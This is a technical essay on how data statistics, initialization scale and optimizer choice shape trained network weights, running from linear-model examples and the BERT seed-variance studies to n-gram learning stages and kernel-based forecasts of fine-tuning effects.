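Suppose a linear model has a single training example, the input (2, 1) with target 2. Any weights with $2\beta_1 + \beta_2 = 2$ fit it exactly. The covariance matrix has no inverse here, so the formula $\Sigma^{-1}c$ can't be used. Among the exact solutions, (0.8, 0.4) has the smallest squared length, 0.8, while (1, 0) has the smallest sum of absolute values, 1. For the new input (0, 1), the first solution predicts 0.4 and the second predicts 0.

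Gradient descent on an ordinary linear model that starts at zero reaches (0.8, 0.4), because every update is a multiple of (2, 1). Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, studied a diagonal linear network, which can represent the same functions but builds each coefficient from two weights:

$$\beta_i = u_i^2 - v_i^2 .$$

All the weights start at the same value α, so the coefficients start at zero whatever α is. The gradient for $u_i$ contains $u_i$ itself, so each weight grows or shrinks in proportion to its current size. With s for a multiple of the error accumulated over training, this gives $u_i = \alpha e^{x_i s}$ and $v_i = \alpha e^{-x_i s}$, and therefore

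$$\beta_i = \alpha^2\left(e^{2x_i s} - e^{-2x_i s}\right).$$

Training stops when s is large enough for the model to predict 2. If α is large, a tiny s is enough, so the exponentials are nearly straight lines and the coefficients are proportional to the inputs. If α is small, the weights have to grow many times over, and the first input's faster growth compounds.

| Starting size α | $\beta_1$ | $\beta_2$ |
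|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.010 |

Large starting weights lead to the lazy regime and small ones to the feature-learning regime. Woodworth and colleagues proved that when the network ends up fitting a dataset exactly, the final coefficients minimize a penalty that depends only on α, the size of the starting weights. As α shrinks, this penalty changes gradually from the squared length of the coefficient vector to the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. The final coefficients therefore depend on the starting size, but they can still be predicted from the data if α is known.

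Which solution training reaches can greatly affect accuracy. If only a few of many inputs affect the target, the solution with the smallest sum of absolute weights needs a number of examples roughly proportional to the number of relevant inputs times the logarithm of the total number of inputs, while the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights needs a number proportional to the total. Training gets very close to the first solution only when α, the scale of the starting weights, is exponentially small, so many real training runs probably end somewhere between the two.

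*On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (2021) found that a strong imbalance between the starting weights of the two layers also pushes such a network towards the lazy solution, even if the weights are fairly small. For classification, *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (2020) points out that training for long enough leads to the feature-learning solution from starting weights of any size, though this may take longer than anyone trains in practice.

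### What the optimizer changes

Sign descent is an optimizer that changes every weight by the same fixed amount at each step and uses the gradient only to decide whether each weight goes up or down. Theorists use it as a simple stand-in for Adam, a common optimizer for language models. In the example above, sign descent increases both weights of an ordinary linear model at the same rate, so they reach (0.67, 0.67). The data and starting weights are the same as for gradient descent, but the model now predicts 0.67 for the input (0, 1).

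Even when the data allow only one solution, the optimizer affects how training reaches it. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) describes a linear model that predicts the next word from the current one, with a separate weight for every pair of words. The best weight for a pair is the probability that the second word follows the first, which is the pair's frequency divided by the first word's frequency.

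From a start at zero, gradient descent on half the squared error gives, after t steps,

$$W_{ij}(t) = \big[1-(1-\eta P(i))^t\big]\,P(j\mid i),$$

where P(i) is the frequency of the first word. Under sign descent, each weight rises by η per step until it reaches about the right value, however rare the word is. Take one word that makes up 10% of a text and another that makes up 0.1%, each always followed by one particular word. After 50 steps of gradient descent with a learning rate of 1, the weights for these two pairs are 0.99 and 0.05. Sign descent with steps of 0.01 brings both to 0.50.

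In Im and colleagues' formula for a transformer's early weights, rare words likewise have weaker associations than common ones. With sign descent, the first step would instead give every pair an entry of the same size, and the entry's sign would show only whether the second word follows the first more or less often than a uniform guess. Enoch and Dohmatob also summarize work by Kunstner and Bach on how many steps such models take to train when a few words are very common and most are rare. The number depends on vocabulary size, and it does so differently for gradient descent and sign descent.

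Some settings have effects simple enough to include in a theory. Simon and colleagues describe a rule for training on small batches. If one doubles both the learning rate and the batch size and halves the number of steps, the weights often follow nearly the same path. They also report that, for several optimizers that use all the data at each step, the weights of realistic networks closely follow a smooth curve calculated with an added penalty on sharply curved regions of the loss. The settings determine the penalty's form and strength. Nobody has fully extended this result to training on small batches, which is how developers train large models.

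### First-layer filters from image patches

Convolutional networks apply a set of small filters to every patch of an image. In *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, Chowers and Weiss (2022) measured how much these filters depend on their random starting weights. They split the image patches into principal components and calculated how strongly the filters, taken together, respond to each one. This gives an energy profile, whose squared entries are the diagonal of the first layer's weight Gram matrix in principal-component coordinates, divided by the number of filters.

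The profiles of networks with different random seeds had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 on three image datasets. (A seed is the number that fixes all the random choices in a training run.) The correlations between two different architectures were 0.80 to 0.92. The trained profiles had almost no correlation with the starting ones, so the similarity comes from training.

Chowers and Weiss explained it with a linear network. If a principal component has variance $\lambda_i^2$ and correlation $c_i$ with the target, gradient descent on a linear model gives it a weight of $c_i\,[1-(1-\eta\lambda_i^2)^t]/\lambda_i^2$ after t steps. They assumed that the labels have no real correlation with any single patch component, and they found this to be nearly true in two image datasets. A finite dataset still contains small accidental correlations, whose typical size is proportional to $\lambda_i$. The energy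 profile is therefore

$$e_i \;\propto\; \frac{1-(1-\eta\lambda_i^2)^t}{\lambda_i}.$$

For example, take three components with variances 1, 0.1 and 0.01, and a learning rate of 0.1. Relative to the first component, the energies are:

| Steps | Variance 1 | Variance 0.1 | Variance 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 1 | 2.00 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 3.16 | 10.0 |

At first the filters respond most to the strongest component. Much later they respond most to the weakest, which evens out the variances of the patches. In between, they respond most to components of intermediate strength. Real networks also show this pattern, with the greatest sensitivity to patterns of intermediate fineness.

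The formula's predictions correlated at 0.90 to 0.96 with the profiles of real nonlinear networks. But Chowers and Weiss chose the number of steps t that fitted best, so the patch statistics predict a family of curves, one for each t. Their interventions are better evidence. When they amplified one component in all the images, the networks' profiles changed as the formula predicted. When they trained on random labels, the profiles hardly changed, correlating at 0.90 to 0.96 with the originals. But when they defined the classes by the strength of one patch component, which breaks the assumption about labels, the profiles for true and random labels no longer matched.

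Networks converge on this profile because of how gradient descent works on the statistics of image patches. The profile doesn't seem to help them much in recognizing objects, since deep networks whose first layer stayed frozen at its random starting weights performed about as well as fully trained ones. Looking only for the weights with the lowest loss would therefore miss this regularity.

### Weights as draws from a learned distribution

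Deeper layers are harder to compare between runs, because each layer's input comes from neurons that differ from one run to the next. *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes* (Guth, Ménard and colleagues, 2023) proposes a model, called the rainbow model, in which a layer's neurons are independent random draws from a distribution that is the same in every training run, apart from a rotation. In a wide network, drawing different neurons in one layer only rotates that layer's activity, and the next layer's distribution rotates to match.

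In the simplest version, the distribution is Gaussian with mean zero, so the covariance of the weights describes it completely. One can estimate this covariance by dividing the layer's weight Gram matrix by the number of neurons. Guth and colleagues tested the model by building new networks from these covariances:

1. Draw new first-layer weights at random, with the same covariance as in the trained network.
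2. Run the training images through the new layer and find the rotation that best matches its activity to that of the trained network.
3. Rotate the covariance of the next layer in the same way, draw new weights from it, and continue up to the last hidden layer.

Guth and colleagues used networks with seven hidden layers and fixed spatial filters, so training changed only how the networks combined the filters' outputs. The trained network classified 92% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The widest resampled network reached 85%, or 89% after they retrained its final classifier. Gradient descent had not set any of its hidden weights individually, so the covariances evidently contain most of what the hidden layers had learned. Accuracy alone is weaker evidence, because they cite a kernel that reaches 90% without any learned features.

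They also followed the weights during training. Along each main direction of the final covariance, the pattern of weights across neurons stayed nearly the same and only its overall size changed. The trained weights were therefore approximately the starting weights, stretched along certain directions:

$$W_{\text{trained}} \approx W_{\text{start}}\,C^{1/2},$$

where C is the covariance of the layer's trained weights. One can practically recover the starting weights from the trained ones by undoing the stretch. Someone who knew C and the random start could thus approximate every individual weight in the layer. Such a lasting trace of the start also makes it less surprising that some traits pass from one model to another only if both began with the same weights.

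C comes from trained networks, so this isn't yet a prediction from data statistics alone. Guth and colleagues found a partial substitute that needs no labels. The strongest principal components of a layer's input activity cover nearly the same directions as the strongest directions of its weights. One could draw a first layer using the covariance of the images, measure the covariance of that layer's activity, and repeat the process for each later layer. The approximation is good in the early layers and gets worse in the deeper ones, where the labels matter more. It also gives only the directions, not how much training stretches the weights along each one.

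The Gaussian version gets worse as networks get narrower, and it didn't work for ImageNet at the widths used in practice. Ordinary convolutional networks also learn filters for edges at particular angles, which a single Gaussian distribution can't produce. When Guth and colleagues compared the activity of ImageNet networks of different widths, activity in most layers became more similar as the networks got wider, but in the last few layers the difference between networks was still about as large as the activity.

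### The same test score, different rules

If the rainbow model held exactly, all sufficiently wide networks trained on the same data would compute nearly the same function. A well-known experiment found something quite different. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned one pretrained copy of the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and in the starting weights of a small classifier on top of the model.

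On new examples of the same kind, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two models gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on sentence pairs that expose the common shortcut of answering "yes" whenever all the words of the second sentence appear in the first. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

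The shortcut and attending to word order fit the training data about equally well, much as the weights (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.4) both fit the input (2, 1). In that example, the size of the starting weights determined which solution training reached, and the outcome could be calculated. With BERT, every run used the developers' same settings, and the outcome depended on the random seed. Results were still reasonably consistent in five of the six main categories of test sentences.

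Some differences between runs are only noise from the limited number of test examples. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on another task. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, but this would fall to an estimated 0.21 with unlimited test examples. For the larger model, the two figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of its variation was real. A range from 0% to 66.2% is too wide for this kind of noise to explain.

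*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that later work on the 100 models found those using the shortcut and those using word order in separate basins, with a barrier of higher loss between them. Guth and colleagues expect a single connected basin for wide networks that obey the Gaussian rainbow model, so either BERT is too narrow for that result or fine-tuning breaks the rainbow model's assumptions. Guth and colleagues' accuracy tests couldn't have revealed such a split because they used images of the same kind as the training set, and the 100 BERT models would also have looked interchangeable in a test like that.

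### Language models with different seeds

The 100 copies of BERT shared their pretraining. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) examines how much language models vary when trained from scratch, using ten runs at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. The runs used the same data and settings but different seeds, which changed both the starting weights and which data went into each batch.

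Average accuracy was similar across seeds except in two of the 50 runs, both of 410-million-parameter models whose loss suddenly jumped during training. Individual answers varied more. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical answers. On multiple-choice science questions, κ peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there until training ended at step 143,000. If two models each chose evenly among four options, a κ of 0.5 would mean they gave the same answer 62.5% of the time.

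We would expect the early peak if simple corpus statistics determine what a model learns first and chance has more influence later, but the experiment didn't test this explanation. The models are also small and get many questions wrong, which leaves more room for disagreement than right answers would.

Van der Wal and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read information such as parts of speech or sentiment from a model's internal activity. How much the probes could read and how fast the relevant directions changed followed nearly the same course for every seed. This shows that the runs learn similar information at similar times, but it doesn't directly compare their representations. It is also unclear whether larger models vary as much, since the largest here had 410 million parameters.

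### Whether different models converge

Models trained on different data may also resemble each other. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that the representations of more capable models converge on a shared model of reality, even if one model learned from images and the other from text. If they are right, much of a model's representation doesn't depend on the seed or the particular dataset. Researchers have since disagreed about what "converge" means.

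To compare a vision model with a language model, researchers give the vision model a set of pictures and the language model their captions. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the two models' full tables of similarities between items. Another measure, mutual nearest neighbours, lists the ten items closest to each item in each model and counts how many the two lists share.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger models can score higher on similarity measures without being more alike. For two sets of pure noise with n items and d dimensions, linear CKA is about d/(n + d). With 1,024 items, it is 0.50 for 1,024 dimensions and 0.89 for 8,192. The expected overlap of neighbours for the same noise is about 1%, whatever the number of dimensions. Researchers also tend to report the best match among all pairs of layers, which can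 raise the scores of deeper models because they have more pairs.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by repeatedly shuffling which caption belongs to which picture and recalculating the best match each time. They set the zero point at the score that only 5% of shuffles exceeded. With a zero point of 0.4, for example, a raw score of 0.55 becomes (0.55 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4) = 0.25.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between the score and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA but stayed near 0.85 for shared neighbours. They concluded that models converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the distances between them. Huh and colleagues had already found only a "very weak trend" with CKA, as quoted in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), so this is less of a reversal than it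 sounds.

You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, objected that this comparison changed two things at once. The shared-neighbour measure is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. They added a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each model, they connected all the items into one network with the shortest possible total length, then counted the links that two models shared. After the same correction, this overlap still generally rose with model size. When they also required the lengths of the links to agree, the trend flattened, both for close neighbours and for the whole set. The trend therefore seems to depend more on whether a measure uses distances than on whether it is local or global. A formula like the one for word embeddings predicts inner products, which determine distances, so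 its results for one corpus may not carry over to a model trained on something else.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) disputes the correction, arguing that taking the maximum over layers before correcting can remove the CKA trend. Global convergence therefore remains an open question.

Models can also be similar for reasons other than shared data. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found a similarity (CKA) of 0.612 between trained models, but 0.864 between models with random weights. By that measure, training made the models less alike, and much of their similarity came from the architecture and was present before training.

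## What pairwise statistics leave out

A formula for trained weights would need the right data statistics as input even if chance played no part in training. Most formulas so far use averages over pairs, such as the covariance matrix, the input-output correlation or a table of word pairs. Networks can learn some tasks for which these averages contain no information about the target.

### Exclusive-or

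Take two independent inputs, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a target y equal to their product. Apart from the coding, this is the logical operation exclusive-or, because the target depends only on whether the inputs differ. There are four equally likely cases:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $y$ | $x_1y$ | $x_2y$ | $x_1x_2y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
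| −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| **Average** | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

For exclusive-or, the covariance matrix Σ is the identity and the input-output correlation c is zero. Random labels would give the same Σ and c. A linear model therefore trains identically on both tasks, and its weights shrink to zero. The tasks differ only in the average of $x_1x_2y$, which is 1 for exclusive-or and 0 for random labels.

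A network with a hidden layer does respond to this average. Consider a ReLU neuron with incoming weights (0.5, 0.2) and outgoing weight a, early in training, when the network's output is close to zero and the error is about y. The neuron is active exactly when $x_1 = 1$, so one can write its on-off switch as $(1+x_1)/2$. The average gradient step for the second weight is then

$$\eta a\;\overline{y\,x_2\,\tfrac{1+x_1}{2}} = \frac{\eta a}{2}\left(\overline{x_2y} + \overline{x_1x_2y}\right) = \frac{\eta a}{2}.$$

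The nonlinearity has supplied the missing factor $x_1$. The same calculation gives zero for the first weight. If a is positive, the second weight grows until the neuron points along (1, 1). If a is negative, it falls until the neuron points along (1, −1). Four neurons of this kind are enough to represent the target exactly, because

$$x_1x_2 = \tfrac12\big(|x_1+x_2| - |x_1-x_2|\big)$$

and each absolute value takes two ReLU neurons.

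### The information exponent

Two inputs form only one pair, but with many inputs, a target that low-order averages don't reveal can take far more examples to learn. Theorists measure this difficulty with the information exponent. Suppose there are d independent Gaussian inputs with variance 1, and the target depends only on z, the input's component along one unknown direction. The information exponent is the lowest nonzero degree at which the target overlaps with one of the Hermite polynomials from the kernel account. If the exponent is k, the direction appears only in averages of the target times at least k inputs. The exponent can be lower than the target's degree. For example, z³ has exponent 1 because the average of z³ times z is 3.

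Random starting weights barely overlap with the right direction. With d = 1,000 inputs, the typical overlap m is $1/\sqrt{1000}$, about 0.03. The average gradient pulls a neuron towards that direction with a strength proportional to $m^{k-1}$, which is 1 for k = 1 but 0.001 for k = 3. The gradient from a single example is also noisy, so a weaker pull requires a smaller learning rate. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath proved in 2021 that a single neuron trained on a fresh example at every step needs about $d^{k-1}$ examples when k is 3 or more. For smaller k it needs about d, apart from logarithmic factors.

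| Target | Information exponent | Rough number of examples for d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| z | 1 | a thousand |
| z² − 1 | 2 | several thousand |
| z³ − 3z | 3 | a million |
| z⁴ − 6z² + 3 | 4 | a billion |

Reusing examples changes these numbers a lot. After a step on an example with input x and target y, the weights contain a small multiple of yx. When the example is reused, this term shifts the neuron's total input by an amount proportional to y, so the next update contains y². For the cubic target, y² is correlated with z² − 1 (their average product is 36), so the direction is no harder to find than with an exponent of 2. Lee, Oko, Suzuki and Wu proved in 2024 that a form of gradient descent with reuse can learn any fixed polynomial of one direction from about d examples, again apart from logarithmic factors.

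Which statistics matter therefore depends on how often the model sees each example. A summary could leave out averages that contain y² if the model trains on its data once, but might need them if the model trains on the same images 200 times.

### Means first, then covariances

In natural tasks, unlike in exclusive-or, low-order statistics usually reveal part of the target, and networks tend to learn that part first. *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) found that networks first learn an essentially linear classifier. In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) asked instead which properties of the data the network uses at each stage of training.

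The first example is a single neuron that separates two classes of points. Its weights first point along the difference between the class means, then turn towards Fisher's linear discriminant, which also takes the covariance within each class into account. Later, averages over four inputs turn them further towards the best boundary. The function doesn't become more complicated, since its boundary is always a straight line, but the weights come to depend on more complicated statistics. The two-input linear model went through the same first two stages when its weights moved from the direction of c to $\Sigma^{-1}c$.

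The calculation doesn't extend easily to deeper networks, so Refinetti and colleagues made imitations of CIFAR-10. For the crudest, they drew the images of each class from a Gaussian distribution with that class's mean and covariance. They made two better imitations with generative neural networks, which produce images resembling their training data. The researchers then trained ResNet18, a standard image network, on the real images and on each imitation, starting from the same weights, and tested it on real images. The network trained on the Gaussian images performed about as well as the one trained on real images for about 50 steps, and the networks trained on the better imitations did so for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps. The imitations ranked similarly in other architectures and in a ResNet18 that started from pretrained weights.

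Fifty steps is about an eighth of one pass through the data, in a training run of 200 passes. The Gaussian images also contain more than pairwise information, because a separate covariance matrix for each class involves three variables, the two inputs and the label. These matrices would reveal exclusive-or, since the covariance of the two inputs is 1 in one class and −1 in the other.

In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024), Belrose, Pope and colleagues reversed the experiment by training on real images and testing on altered ones. In one test, they edited images of one class just enough to give them the mean and covariance of another. After about 1,000 training steps, a ConvNeXt network assigned more than 40% of the edited CIFAR-10 images to that other class. A network unaffected by the edit would have assigned hardly any to it. In another test, they generated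 images that had a class's mean and covariance but were otherwise as random as possible. Networks classified these fairly well early in training and then got worse, often ending below chance.

The decline was small on MNIST, where the generated digits are clearly recognizable, even though the Hermite ansatz did poorly on that dataset. The two results probably differ because the ansatz uses a single covariance matrix for all ten digits, and a mixture of ten different Gaussians can be far from Gaussian.

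### From single words to longer phrases

In text, the corresponding statistics are n-gram frequencies, or how often each sequence of n words or tokens occurs. Belrose and colleagues proved that when each token is written as a one-hot vector, these frequencies are the moments of the data (averages of products of variables). They tested the Pythia language models on random text that matched real text only in its token frequencies or its bigram frequencies. The loss on this text reached a low point between training steps 64 and 256 and then rose until about step 1,000, which fits Pythia's drift away from Im and colleagues' early predictions. It later fell again, apparently because the models had learned to pick up the statistics of the text they were given.

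In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) studied 1,418 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, including two architectures other than the transformer. In all of the models, the probabilities the model gave words correlated most strongly with word frequency at first, then with bigram probability, and so on up to 5-grams. At an early peak, a word's frequency, its 5-gram probability and its similarity in meaning to the preceding words together explained 86% to 98% of the variance in the models' log probabilities. That share then fell, most of all in the largest models, but stayed at half or more.

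The three quantities explain a lot, but the result doesn't show that pairwise statistics are enough, because a 5-gram probability already involves five words at a time. The largest models also started to do better than small ones on standard benchmarks during the same period that the fit got worse, so the three quantities probably fail to explain much of what makes these models useful.

Traces of the bigram stage remain in trained models. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, searched trained models for small sets of weights that produce bigram predictions when all other weights are set to zero. About 10 million weights were enough in models of any size up to a billion parameters. In Pythia 1B, 0.17% of the weights outside the embeddings gave predictions that correlated at 0.96 with true bigram predictions, compared with 0.63 for the full model. Such a search can find sets that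 approximate bigram predictions less well even in untrained models, but removing the weights found in trained models badly damaged those models. The largest share of these weights was in the first MLP layer, which Im and colleagues' formulas leave out. A trained model can therefore keep its bigram table in a different place from where those formulas put it.

Simplicity may not be what causes the order in which models learn patterns. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Position* that the bias may instead be towards patterns that occur often. Simplicity and frequency are hard to separate, since a phrase can't be more frequent than the words in it. One could test them separately by comparing a common five-word phrase with a rare word pair. If frequency determines the order, models should learn the phrase first.

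### Why training pauses between stages

*Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (Varre, Yüce and Flammarion, 2025) studies a task where the stages are especially clear. Each training sequence comes from its own random n-gram table. The model can't store all these tables in its weights, so it has to count within the sequence. During training, the loss falls in steps, with long plateaus at the levels reached by counting single tokens, then bigrams, then trigrams.

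In a simplified two-layer transformer, the weights that count shorter n-grams are provably near-stationary points, where the average update is almost zero. Suppose the last two tokens matter but the model uses only the last one. If it already makes the best possible prediction from that token, its errors average to zero for each value of the token. The part of the model that would use the earlier token is switched off, so the gradient contains only these averages and vanishes. The linear model had the same problem with exclusive-or, where the averages in its gradient contained no information about the target.

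In an experiment with trigrams, the two attention heads in the first layer at first attended equally to all earlier tokens, then both attended to the previous token. After another plateau, one of them switched to the token before that. The theorem holds only in the limit of infinitely long sequences and infinitely large weights. It also doesn't determine how long a plateau lasts, since noise or the curvature of the loss eventually moves the weights away. On this task, counts can therefore predict what the model has learned on a plateau, but not when the plateau will end.

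### Adding higher-order statistics

Adding higher-order statistics to the summary sometimes works well. Suppose exclusive-or is hidden among 1,000 inputs, with target $y = x_1x_2$ and the other 998 inputs irrelevant. Of the 499,500 averages of the form $x_ix_jy$, only the one for $x_1x_2$ has a nonzero true value. With 1,000 examples, that average is 1 while the others rarely exceed 0.17 by chance, and an ordinary laptop can find it quickly.

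In natural data, many of these averages are nonzero, so one can't pick out a single one and ignore the rest. The full table grows quickly with the size of the groups. 1,000 variables have about 500,000 pairs, 167 million triples and 42 billion groups of four, counting repeats such as $x_1x_1x_2$. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the covariance matrix has 4.7 million distinct entries, about a thirtieth of the 154 million numbers in the training set. The table of triples has 4.8 billion entries, about thirty times as many as the training set.

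Text has a similar problem, because most combinations of tokens are rare even in a large corpus. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) counted about 130 million distinct bigrams in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, but only about 33 million of them occurred more than five times. Longer n-grams are rarer still, and at some length nearly every one occurs only once, so a table of their counts is just the corpus in another form. Belrose and colleagues left out even pairs of non-adjacent tokens, because including them would have taken too much memory.

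Barkeshli and colleagues' results also indicate how much a bigram table leaves out. They used the losses of small transformers to estimate how unpredictable the next token is. In text generated from the bigram table, the uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among about 220 equally likely tokens, compared with about 24 in natural text, and larger models would lower the natural-text number further. The bigram table would also be a misleading guide to the benefits of a larger model. Doubling the number of parameters roughly halved the part of the loss that a larger model can remove on bigram text, but reduced it by only about 30% on natural text.

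A model has to store less than the number of table entries suggests. Chang and Bergen's subnetworks reproduced bigram predictions quite well with 10 million weights plus the embeddings, although a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion possible pairs. But compressing a table before training requires a method for deciding what to keep. For pairs, the eigenmodes of a matrix provide one, which made the formula for word embeddings possible. But finding the best compression of a table of triples is NP-hard in general.

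Using a summary of the data is simpler than training only if measuring the summary and calculating the weights from it take less work than training the network. Refinetti and colleagues found even the measurement difficult. They wanted synthetic images that matched the real ones up to the third order and had no higher-order structure, but no such distribution exists, because cumulants (the part of each statistic that lower orders don't already explain) either stop at the second order or continue forever. They therefore used generative networks, so their better summaries of the data also came from training.

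In the same experiment, the images from the two generative networks almost certainly differed in their third- and fourth-order statistics. Yet networks trained on the two sets performed alike long after the network trained on Gaussian images had fallen behind. Refinetti and colleagues take this as a sign that only part of the higher-order statistics matters at that stage. If so, a much shorter summary might be enough, provided one can find the relevant part.

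### Hidden variables as a shorter summary

One way to shorten the summary is to describe what produces the statistics instead of listing them. Karkada and colleagues' explanation of the circle of months did this with the time of year. The same assumptions also give the frequency of any three words together:

$$P_{ijk} = P_iP_jP_k\,\big(1 + K_{ij} + K_{jk} + K_{ik} + T_{ijk}\big),$$

where $K_{ij}$ is the seasonal term from the formula for pairs and $T_{ijk}$ is the average product of all three words' seasonal bumps. Going from pairs to triples takes no new measurements. For 10,000 words, the summary consists of 10,000 frequencies, 10,000 seasons and the shape of the bump, while a table of triples would have 167 billion entries.

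Hierarchical models arrange such hidden variables in levels. For example, every sentence in an artificial language might start as one of ten symbols. Each symbol turns into a pair of lower-level symbols, so three rounds produce eight words. If each level has ten symbols to replace and each symbol has four possible replacements, the language has 3 × 10 × 4 = 120 rules. If no two rules at the same level produce the same pair, the rules generate 163,840 different sentences. The words in a sentence depend on one another in groups of up to eight, but the 120 rules describe all these dependencies.

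Low-order statistics can help recover such rules. Two word pairs that come from the same symbol are interchangeable, so they occur with the same other words at the same rates. One can group these pairs, treat each group as a single symbol, and repeat this one level up. The interchangeability mapping in Im and colleagues' formulas does something similar for single words.

Simon and colleagues note that researchers routinely use hierarchical models for images and text, and ask whether a model with free parameters, fitted to the data, could describe the relevant structure of a dataset. This looks like the best answer to the problem of size, but nobody has such a model for natural text. Fitting one would itself be a learning problem, and a model accurate enough to replace the corpus might be as large as the network whose weights it was supposed to predict. In the language cases that work so far,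 such as the months of the year and the categories in WordNet, people already knew the hidden structure.

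## Forecasting a model's dispositions from its training data

No short summary of natural text can yet replace the corpus for predicting a model's weights, but a developer may not need to predict every weight. Before training a model on a new dataset, they might only want to know how much more often it will flatter users afterwards. That single number may be predictable even if the weights are not.

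Forecasting a model's disposition requires a way to measure it, such as the share of a fixed set of questions on which the model picks a flattering answer. It also requires a statistic of the data that is available before the training run, and evidence that this statistic predicts the measurement. That evidence should come from datasets and models that were not used to choose the statistic.

### The case for a mechanics of learning

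Simon and colleagues (2026) hope that a mechanics of learning will support AI engineering as physics supports other kinds of engineering. Their goals include predictive tools for designing datasets and rigorous foundations for safety work. They expect that powerful AI will need some regulation, and point out that a technology nobody can clearly describe is hard to regulate. A theory that identified the variables that matter would make oversight easier.

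A theory that predicts trained weights from data statistics could also support interpretability, the study of the mechanisms inside trained networks. Interpretability researchers often assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in a model's internal activity. If theorists could derive such directions from data statistics, as Karkada and colleagues did for the months of the year, they could work out when the assumption holds. Even an incomplete theory could be useful. Simon and colleagues mention partial theories that already help, such as rules for carrying settings over from small models to large ones.

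They also acknowledge that this is far from predicting a disposition. They compare the mechanics of learning to physics, interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals to psychology. Physics is the furthest from psychology, and they expect the mechanics of learning to be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own. Nobody can write a formula that distinguishes dogs from cats by their pixels, and defining "flattering" by word counts is no easier. Forecasts therefore need another source of meaning, which in nearly all cases so far has been an already trained model.

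### Why fine-tuning is easier to predict

Fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further, usually on a much smaller dataset. Developers know the starting weights exactly, and these weights often don't have to change much. If they change little enough, the linearized network from the kernel account applies, with the pretrained weights in place of random ones. The kernel then reflects what the model has already learned about which inputs are alike.

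Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested this on RoBERTa, a language model with about 125 million parameters. They used 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 labelled examples per class, and rephrased each task as filling in a blank, for example by adding "It was ___" to a review. If the model can already fill in the blank fairly well, its errors are small and its weights need to change only a little. They proved that fine-tuning follows a fixed kernel in the limit of infinite width if the pretrained model solves the task perfectly in that limit.

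Kernel regression did about as well as fine-tuning on 12 of the 14 tasks. On eight of them, fine-tuning also behaved like a kernel method. The standard was lenient, since the linearized model only had to achieve half of the improvement from fine-tuning. On a sentiment task with 16 examples per class, the kernel reached 88.3% accuracy and fine-tuning 89.0%. On sorting questions by type, the kernel reached 56.0% and fine-tuning 80.3%. The prompt for that task was just a colon, which Malladi and colleagues think gave the model too little information about the task.

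When the linear approximation holds, one can estimate how training on one example changes the answer to another. Suppose that there are only two possible answers, and let p(x) be the probability that the model flatters the user in response to prompt x. After one step of training on a flattering answer to x, the change for another prompt x′ is approximately

$$\Delta \log p(x') \approx \eta\,\big(1-p(x')\big)\,K(x',x)\,\big(1-p(x)\big),$$

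where K is the neural tangent kernel at the current weights. This is a two-answer version of a formula from Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, which *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) states for a full vocabulary. If x asks about a bad business plan and x′ about a bad poem, p(x) might be 0.2 and p(x′) 0.1. With ηK equal to 0.5, the logarithm rises by 0.36, and the probability of flattery about the poem goes from 10% to about 14%. Training on answers about business has changed the model's behaviour towards poets.

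A real training run takes many steps, and the kernel can change between them. According to *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025), Ren and Sutherland found that the relative influence of one example on others stays roughly stable while a language model is being fine-tuned. This stability is a weaker condition than a fixed kernel, but it would let a developer rank examples by influence before training.

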